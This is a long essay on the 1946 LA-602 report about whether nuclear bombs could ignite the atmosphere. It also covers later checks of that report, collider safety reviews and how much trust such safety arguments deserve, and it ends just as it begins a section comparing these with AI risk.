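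The Trinity bomb exploded on July 16, 1945, with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. James Conant expected a quick flash, and when the light seemed to last for seconds, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

The earliest full calculation now publicly available is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. The wartime argument was probably similar, but without the text nobody can tell how careful it was or how large a margin it gave. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risks had been greater before Trinity because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast.

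### Choosing the most dangerous reaction

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began by asking which nuclei in the air could release enough energy to matter. Oxygen and the rare gases are too stable to release much. Nitrogen-14, which makes up most of the air, is less stable. Two nitrogen nuclei can react to form a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, compared with about 200 MeV when a uranium nucleus splits.

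Next they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the size of the target one nucleus presents to another, and measure it in barns (10^-24 square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen.

Where the facts were doubtful, they held that "the policy should be adopted of exaggerating the dangers". They assumed a cross section of 2 barns, roughly the full geometrical size of two nitrogen nuclei, so that every pair that touched would fuse. In reality, many would bounce off each other or swap a few particles. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, although most of the possible reactions release less. Only the merging of both nuclei into a single silicon nucleus releases more, but it is rare and its energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not heat the air nearby.

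Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, and the repulsion reaches nearly 9 MeV when they just touch. Nuclei with less energy than that can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, the probability of which George Gamow had worked out in 1928. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation twice, once with Gamow's formula and once with a constant cross section of 2 barns, which ignored the repulsion.

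They also considered hydrogen, because a bomb at sea could fill the air with steam. A hydrogen nucleus is a smaller target than a nitrogen nucleus, and they concluded that its reactions could not add much heat. The neutrons and alpha particles from nitrogen fusion might also react with other nitrogen nuclei, but the measured cross sections for these reactions were only about an eighth of a barn even at their peaks.

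### Energy gained and energy lost

With these assumptions, anyone can rework the heating rate. If n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ the cross section, v their average relative speed and Q the energy per reaction, then

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × n × σ × v × Q

The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. In ordinary air, n is about 4 × 10^19. Physicists often give very high temperatures in MeV too, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 19,000 kilometres per second, so a nucleus would fuse after about 7 microseconds on average. The gain is then 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

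The air loses energy through its electrons, which at these temperatures have separated from their atoms and move freely. When a fast electron passes a nucleus, the electrical attraction bends its path and it gives off an X-ray. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Hot, thin air is transparent to the X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

Fusion heats the nuclei first, and the nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons through collisions, so the electrons stay cooler than the nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and used it to calculate how fast the electrons radiate energy away.

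They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. At low temperatures it is enormous, because electrical repulsion keeps almost all nitrogen nuclei apart while the electrons radiate freely. It falls as the temperature rises, and just above 10 MeV it reaches about 1.6, the lowest value they found. The air would then lose about 2.1 MeV per nucleus per microsecond and regain 1.3 from fusion, so it would cool within tens of microseconds. In the report's abstract, which Wiescher quotes, they describe this fall in the safety factor as "disquieting".

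### What if the radiation cannot escape?

The losses depend on X-rays leaving the hot air, but Wiescher and Langanke explain that Trinity's fireball was opaque for its first milliseconds and held its heat in. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that the air still would not ignite, because the trapped radiation would also have to be heated, and that would take far more heat than fusion could supply.

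The energy of trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air fused and released 8.85 MeV, half of the 17.7 MeV from each reaction, the total would be about 57 million joules. Radiation at about 17 million degrees contains that much energy in the same volume, so the air could not get hotter than this even if it used up all its nitrogen and lost no energy. This limit is close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun and 7,000 times lower than a temperature of 10 MeV. Nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse at 17 million degrees, so the air could never reach even this limit by burning.

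Ignition therefore fails in transparent air because the heat escapes, and in opaque air because the radiation absorbs it. Between these extremes is a hot region large enough for some X-rays to hit electrons on their way out, a process Compton had discovered and which is now called Compton scattering. In air this hot, the electrons have more energy than most of the X-rays, so on average they lose energy to the X-rays when they collide. This makes the air lose energy faster than it would through bremsstrahlung alone.

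The number of electrons in air implies that a low-energy X-ray would travel about 40 metres before such a collision with an electron, and a high-energy one would travel further. The effect is therefore weak in a very small fireball and becomes important as the burning spreads. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that it would stop the reaction long before the burning region was as large as the depth of the atmosphere.

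### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Even without these losses, a small pocket of air at 10 MeV would be no danger, because the alpha particles would escape before sharing their energy with other nitrogen nuclei. In cold air, an alpha particle of about 15 MeV stops within about 20 centimetres. In very hot air, the electrons already move so fast that they hardly slow the particle, and LA-602 puts the average distance it travels at 57 metres. A bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere at least 57 metres in radius to keep the energy in.

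Such a sphere has a volume of 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10^31 nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, because the average energy of a particle in a hot gas is one and a half times the temperature. The total is 6 × 10^32 MeV, or about 10^20 joules, the energy of 23,000 megatons of TNT. Heating the electrons would take more energy, so this is an underestimate.

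Supplying that energy would require about 1,300 tonnes of plutonium to split completely, whereas about one kilogram did so at Trinity. Most of a fission bomb's energy turns into radiation, and LA-602 estimates that at most 1% would heat nuclei in the air, which makes the shortfall at least a hundred times greater.

The abstract gives a much smaller volume, "greater than 1,000 cubic meters", probably because it considers a different reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These heavier products have more electric charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres could hold their energy. The table applies the same arithmetic to both spheres. Tsar Bomba was a Soviet hydrogen bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested.

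| | 57-metre sphere | 7-metre sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 776,000 m³ | 1,400 m³ |
| Energy to heat the nuclei to 10 MeV | 23,000 megatons | 43 megatons |
| Compared with Trinity | 1.2 million times | 2,100 times |
| Compared with Trinity, if 1% heats the air | 120 million times | 210,000 times |
| Compared with Tsar Bomba | 460 times | 0.9 times |

A 1945 bomb had far too little energy for either sphere. For the largest hydrogen bombs, total energy alone does not rule out the smaller one. LA-602 warns that a hydrogen bomb could be more dangerous than its yield suggests, because its light fuel loses less energy as radiation.

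But a bomb can't put all its energy into the surrounding air. The air in the smaller sphere weighs less than two tonnes and Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 tonnes, so the bomb's own material would keep much of the heat. The fuel can't get hot enough either. The fusion of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen in such bombs, releases 17.6 MeV. If the two resulting particles kept all of it, their temperature would be about 6 MeV. The reaction between carbon and oxygen releases only about 10.5 MeV, so at the same rate of fusion its lowest safety factor would be about 2.7 instead of 1.6.

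The factor of 1.6 applies only to air at temperatures that the bomb could not produce, so it was not the margin of safety at Trinity.

### A worst-case bound

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurement of how fast nitrogen fuses, so they used a rate that it could not exceed and showed that the energy losses would still be greater than the energy gained. The losses would therefore also exceed the gain at the true rate, whatever that was. This kind of argument puts an upper bound on the danger, and it gives a margin between losses and gains rather than a probability of ignition.

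The method works only if each exaggeration overstates the danger, which is easy to check in some cases. Two nuclei can hardly fuse much more often than they touch, so 2 barns is a sensible ceiling. The calculation also leaves out the expansion of hot air, which would cool it further. But the physicists had to avoid overestimating the losses. At 10 MeV, if their bremsstrahlung rate had been too high by a factor of 1.6, there would have been no safety margin. They could be more confident about this rate because they understood how electrons radiate much better than how nitrogen nuclei fuse.

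A bound also covers only the processes that someone has thought of. The report could cover the possible nuclear reactions in air, because air contains few kinds of nuclei and conservation of energy and charge limits what each pair can turn into. It could not cover every way burning might spread. It treats the burning region as a sphere and then, once it is large, as a flat front, and it ends by allowing that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going.

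They added that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide because of its shock and radioactivity. By a rough calculation, fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread at all, and unlimited spread less likely still. But the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, so they called further work "highly desirable".

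### Bethe's separate argument

By then Bethe had already argued publicly against ignition. The US Navy was planning to explode atomic bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946, and some scientists feared that an underwater explosion would ignite the sea. One was Percy Bridgman, who would win that year's Nobel Prize in physics. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Bethe (1946) based his argument on the temperature a bomb actually produces, whereas LA-602 covers any temperature.

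The active material is a small part of a bomb's weight and the rest has to warm up too, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. Bethe compared this with about 20 million degrees at the centre of an ordinary star. Even there, hydrogen takes millions of years to use up the available carbon, about 10^14 times slower than an explosion. Two hydrogen nuclei react even more slowly.

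Readers had asked Bethe why stars burn if the sea cannot. A star is so large, and its temperature changes so gradually from the centre to the surface, that radiation takes a very long time to get out. Water around a bomb would be hot only in a small volume and would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce at least 10^26 times too little heat to replace that loss.

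Bethe denied that the calculation stretched existing knowledge too far. The collisions had less energy than those physicists produced in the laboratory, and theory had proved reliable in extrapolating from higher energies to lower ones. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak. Stars offered some further reassurance, since a nucleus that reacted easily at these temperatures would have burned up inside them. But he admitted that the temperatures inside stars were known only from theory. He wanted a new analysis before any test of an improved bomb.

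### Later measurements and challenges

The missing nitrogen measurement came in the early 1950s, from a cyclotron that the US Atomic Energy Commission built at Oak Ridge. Alexander Zucker, who worked on it, recalled that nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In a separate paper, Wiescher says the results confirmed Teller's estimates, which is true if he means that the estimates were a safe upper limit. Later data suggest a cross section of no more than about one barn, which would double the lowest safety factor to about 3.2.

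These measurements appeared in print in 1953, the year after the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike. LA-602 was most concerned with this kind of bomb, but no value for the feared reaction had been published when the first one was detonated.

Public controversy returned in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, warned in the *Bulletin* of an "ultimate catastrophe". He imagined a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and the sea's hydrogen, and repeated odds of ignition from a 1959 magazine article. He wanted someone to redo the calculations on modern computers. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's 1976 reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion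 in a classified letter, citing "extremely conservative calculations".

Dudley accepted some of the criticism but suggested other ways a runaway reaction might start, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor answered that ordinary hydrogen fusion needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. Dudley did not identify an error in the energy balance, but his request for a new calculation was reasonable, and Livermore soon produced one.

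In *Necessary Conditions for the Initiation and Propagation of Nuclear-Detonation Waves in Plane Atmospheres* (1979), Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood examined what a fusion reaction would need in order to spread. They considered cases where the radiation is about as hot as the gas and where the gas is much hotter, and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a detonation. Their approach also addresses much of the concern raised in LA-602 about other modes of burning. If the Earth does not meet a condition that every spreading detonation requires, there is no need to examine each mode separately.

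Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fuses most easily, makes up about one in 6,000 of the ocean's hydrogen atoms. Weaver and Wood also calculated that if it made up one in 300, an explosion of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of Tsar Bomba, could ignite the sea. They were not fully independent of the earlier work, since they worked at a weapons laboratory and Wood was a protégé of Teller's, but they published in an open physics journal where others could check their calculations.

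The recent review by Wiescher and Langanke supports the original conclusion. Wiescher told Advanced Science News (*Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, 2024) that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were, but that the models turned out to be "pretty good". He thinks the atmosphere is too thin to ignite. Even air a hundred times denser, as on Venus, would be less dense than water, and underwater tests did not ignite the oceans.

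Wiescher and Langanke point to one effect that the original analysis passed over. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. LA-602 considered neutrons striking nitrogen only as a possible source of heat, and was right to dismiss the reaction as one.

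## How far such a calculation can be trusted

LA-602 gives no odds that the atmosphere would ignite. The odds that people usually quote come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage that Inside Science reprints, Buck wrote that Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". By her account, the calculated chance was "slightly less", and the work went on.

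Some accounts instead give the odds as "one in three million", including a note that Scientific American added to its interview with Hans Bethe. That is a ninth of Buck's figure of three in a million, or about one in 333,000. Buck's wording is the correct one, since every version goes back to her article. Max Tegmark's Compton constant, a probability of losing control of AI, takes its name from this story.

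The origin of the number is much less clear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it, since LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

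The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because he apparently never corrected her. But Compton had only about three years to do so before he died in 1962. Most likely, he gave Buck a rough idea of the risk he would have accepted, and one of them turned it into the result of a calculation.

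Even as a limit, three in a million is not obviously small. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and multiplying that by the chance gives about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting everyone who would have been born later. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so Compton may have thought of three in a million as practically no risk.

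### What people believed at Trinity

Bethe later recalled dismissing outright the idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1982 he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculation. In 1991 he told Scientific American that his only worry at Trinity had been the initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction, because he had helped to design it. He thought the idea continued to trouble Compton because Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Emil Konopinski's better ones.

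Bethe called ignition impossible in 1976, but he had sounded less certain soon after the war, when he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. He may just have been choosing his words carefully for politicians, and by 1976 physicists had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at Trinity, which also suggests some remaining doubt. But he wrote in the same letter that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, so a greater risk at Trinity could still have been tiny.

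The night before the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves was annoyed at first, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) quotes his later view that the talk had helped to "smooth down the frayed nerves". The offer is not evidence of what Fermi thought the odds were, because nobody could have collected on a bet that the world would end. Bethe was sure that Fermi did not believe in the danger. When James Conant saw the flash, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He recalled that people had been joking about it a few minutes earlier, which may be why it came to mind.

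Most of the serious doubt was about whether the bomb would work. Two days before Trinity, the team at Los Alamos set off a copy of the bomb without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Bethe reviewed the data within hours and concluded that it would probably succeed. In a rehearsal in May, the team had exploded about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material, and the blast threw an estimated 98% of that material into the sky, much more than they had predicted. These were able people, but they were working under pressure and made mistakes. How far the ignition argument can be trusted depends on whether a mistake of that kind could have affected it.

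### Who decided

Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer decided to carry on with the bomb while others studied the risk, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the original reason for running the risk no longer applied, although most of the physicists who had studied the risk no longer believed in it. Groves had ordered the test for July 16 so that President Truman would know the result while he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam.

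In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, criticised how the scientists made this decision. He found no evidence that they had told the civilian authorities about the possibility of atmospheric ignition, and concluded that they had decided among themselves what risk was acceptable. Groves and Conant did know about it, and Conant held a senior civilian post. But hearing Fermi's jokes is different from receiving a report and deciding whether to go ahead, so Ellsberg's criticism is still reasonable.

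In Germany, a muddled form of the question did reach the head of government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no final answer. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star under his rule. Germany never seriously pursued a bomb, but according to Nautilus the reason was that its physicists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not fear of a runaway reaction.

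Percy Bridgman raised a different objection in a letter to Bethe in March 1946, before the tests at Bikini Atoll. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". To him, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also feared that if the public later found the safety argument flimsy, the backlash could end scientific freedom. Someone forwarded the letter to Groves, and the tests went ahead.

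Bridgman had not found an error, and his objection could apply to almost any new experiment. The objection is still reasonable for a calculation like LA-602, because the report could not list possibilities that had been overlooked.

### Model error

Bethe's certainty and Bridgman's doubt are about different things. Bethe meant that the laws of physics do not allow the air to burn, so if he was right, the chance of ignition was always zero. But people deciding whether to explode a bomb also have to consider model error, the chance that the argument for safety is wrong.

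Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including it. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the only one of these quantities that a safety report can supply. When it is extremely low, the second half of the formula contributes most of the risk.

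Suppose ignition is impossible if the argument is sound, so P(X|A) is zero. If there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is more than three times Compton's reported limit, even though the physicists' answer was zero. The table shows how the result changes with these two guessed probabilities.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 10% chance of disaster if flawed | 1% chance of disaster if flawed | 0.1% chance of disaster if flawed |
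|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Only three of the nine results are below three in a million.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. These rates are a rough guide to how often a physics calculation is flawed. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, and many mistakes don't change the conclusion. On the other hand, a paper can have a serious flaw that nobody notices.

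They also distinguish between failures in an argument's theory, its model and its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. A model can be too narrow even if the theory behind it is right. The arithmetic can also go wrong, as it did in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In LA-602, the theory was mostly well tested and others could check the arithmetic. The model was the weakest part, and Konopinski and his co-authors admitted that it might not cover every way burning could spread.

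One objection is that an error in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is fair for ordinary estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has proposed a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

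A more practical weakness of the formula is that there is hardly any evidence on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, so the result depends largely on the number someone chooses. If the chance in the example were 0.001% instead of 1%, the risk would fall from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. The formula is useful for showing that a safety report leaves this chance open, but it can't be used to estimate it.

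### Castle Bravo

Some of the institutions that handled the ignition problem later had a model fail in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test on March 1, 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account that relied on press reports, instead gives an expected yield of 4 to 6 megatons and an actual yield of about 14.

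The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. They treated lithium-7 as almost inert, but a fast enough neutron can split it too, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause more reactions. According to Ord and colleagues, this neglected reaction contributed most of the bomb's energy. The designers left out an important reaction even though they understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high.

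In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compared this failure with the ignition result. He observed that the bomb physicists made two major calculations about fusion and got one right and one wrong. He thought this record was too poor to stake humanity's future on, though he did not conclude that the chance of ignition had been 50%.

The comparison is fair as a warning about overlooked reactions, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo designers tried to predict the yield accurately, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger to find an upper limit. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the middle of the predicted range. If the energy gain in LA-602 had been too low by the same factor, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, but that safety factor applies at over 100 billion degrees. At 11 billion degrees, according to Inside Science, the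 air would lose about a thousand times as much energy as it gained, so a 2.5-fold error would still leave a margin of 400. A real bomb reaches only tens of millions of degrees, where nitrogen fuses far less.

An error as large as Bravo's would therefore not have ignited the atmosphere, but a process that bypassed the energy balance might have, however large the calculation's safety margin.

### The collider reviews

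Fifty years later, particle colliders raised the same kind of question, and physicists had a new kind of evidence to answer it. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary nuclei they touched into the same kind of matter, until they had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this disaster "not plausible", but newspapers covered the story.

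He then helped Jaffe, Busza and colleagues write the laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They considered strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay, in which a violent collision would tip empty space into a different state that spread at the speed of light. For a strangelet disaster, they listed four conditions that would all have to hold: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it survive long enough, their most stable form carries a negative charge, and the collider can make them. They gave reasons to think each condition was unlikely.

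They also argued from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. About 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could have reached us. The collider would add about 2 × 10^11 over ten years. If the natural collisions have not triggered vacuum decay, the chance that the collider would is at most about 2 × 10^−36. The bomb physicists had no natural experiment this close to theirs. An official history of Los Alamos appealed to the general stability of matter in the universe, which is a much looser comparison.

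The strangelet evidence was weaker. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies below RHIC's, without destroying the Moon. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz pointed out a gap in this kind of argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so any strangelet it made would fly off at great speed and probably break up before it stopped. A head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest, which would make it more dangerous.

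Dar, De Rujula and Heinz looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If such collisions can make dangerous strangelets, some would be moving slowly enough to survive. Forming stars would sweep them up and later explode, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, the three physicists estimated that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 2 × 10^−8. But Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might live long enough to do harm at the collider, yet decay in space before it reached a star.

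Kent objected to how both groups had presented their limits. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit was 2 × 10^−8 for a ten-year run, and 500 million years is 50 million such runs, so the limit was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. An early version of the Brookhaven review said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, Jaffe and colleagues removed that reassurance and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

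These limits were upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. But anyone relying on a limit alone has to be willing to accept a risk of that size. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10^−8 means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He worked out from British rules on nuclear waste that a consistent policy would require a risk of human extinction far below 10^−15 a year. The limit for RHIC was about two million times that. He wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help set the acceptable risk well in advance.

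Ord and colleagues added that the argument about exploding stars took around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, much larger than the risk the argument was meant to limit.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had better evidence about the safety of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) noted that some cosmic rays hit the atmosphere with more energy than the LHC's collisions would have. They also used measurements from RHIC, which agreed well with simple models that leave little room for strangelets. RHIC had therefore tested part of the safety argument for the LHC, but its own operators had to start it without those measurements. Four of the five members of the review group worked at CERN.

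The main worry about the LHC was black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano give a series of arguments, each of which would still work if the previous one failed. They first argue that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If black holes somehow lasted and lost their charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, but astronomers can see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

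Ord and colleagues thought this was a good example of how to reduce model error, but they did not think it settled the matter. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantial argument for a number that low. Their standard may be too demanding, since a mistake in a safety argument does not create a strange new danger. But they were right that a very low calculated probability is not enough by itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford, and no one can be anywhere near that confident that an argument contains no mistake.

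### Why survival is weak evidence

The Earth's survival after more than 2,000 nuclear tests and the start-up of both colliders is less reassuring than it seems. If a disaster would leave no survivors, anyone who looks back will find that it has not happened, whether it was very unlikely or they were very lucky. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to natural disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They point out that the Earth's survival for four billion years does not rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilized every 10,000 years. A few planets would escape by luck, and all observers would live on them. Ord and colleagues regard this as a demonstrated flaw in the safety case for RHIC, which had been running for five years when the paper appeared.

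We can get round this problem by looking at things whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. If such disasters were common, we could have seen them happen elsewhere. Vacuum decay is harder to study this way because it spreads at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

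Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur. They reasoned that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before a disaster struck their region. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen to a given planet less than once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely as RHIC to cause a disaster, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from colliders below 10^−12.

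Kent disagreed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a planet is only in danger after it has formed, then a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so its formation date is no evidence about the risk. The argument works only for a disaster that would also have stopped later planets from forming in the same place. This objection is good for asteroids, black holes and strangelets. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region permanently and for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent also noted that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit for colliders to 10^−10.

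Tegmark and Bostrom's limit does not cover disasters that only human technology makes possible. Cosmic rays produce collisions like those in a collider, but nothing in nature heats a large volume of air the way a nuclear bomb does, so astronomical evidence provides no such limit on the risk of ignition. The measurements of nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge are better evidence than the Earth's survival, because the experimenters would have survived to report it if nitrogen had fused much more readily than expected.

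### Independent arguments and wide margins

Nobody can remove model error completely, but a second argument can reduce it if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. There are now three published arguments against atmospheric ignition: Bethe's, which is based on the temperature of the bomb's surroundings, the energy balance in LA-602, and Weaver and Wood's. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

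The flaws may well be related, since all three arguments use the same physics of how nuclei repel each other and how hot matter radiates. If there is a 0.1% chance of an error in something they share, the chance that all three fail is at least 0.1%, and adding a fourth argument of the same kind won't lower that minimum. Kent similarly argued that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC also relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could have undermined both halves of the safety case.

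The calculation gets stronger support from later attempts to ignite deuterium. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought that a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, but Bethe told Scientific American that they later found it very difficult. Deuterium fuses far more readily than nitrogen, so if weapons designers struggled to ignite it when they were trying as hard as they could, it is hard to believe that a bomb would ignite nitrogen by accident.

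Wide margins also make most mistakes harmless, though no less common. Jaffe and colleagues took this view of strangelets, admitting that physicists can't calculate the behaviour of complicated nuclear matter precisely, but they thought the theory could be trusted when it left a margin of many powers of ten. Air at 11 billion degrees could ignite only if the calculation were wrong by a factor of a thousand, and a bomb heats the air to nowhere near that temperature. If only one flaw in 10,000 were that serious, even a 1% chance of a flaw would give a risk of one in a million. The one in 10,000 is a guess, but the wide margin is some reason to choose a low number.

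This reply is convincing for the ignition result as it stands today, but less so for July 1945, when the arguments were secret and only a small group could check them. Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. Bethe's temperature argument already gave a very large margin, so a well-informed physicist should probably have assigned a small risk even then, though nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen fuses.

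## Attempts at an equivalent calculation for AI

Some people who write about AI cite the ignition story as a warning that scientists in a race will risk everyone's lives. Others want AI companies to follow the example of the physicists, who at least tried to calculate the danger before the test.

### A warning about racing

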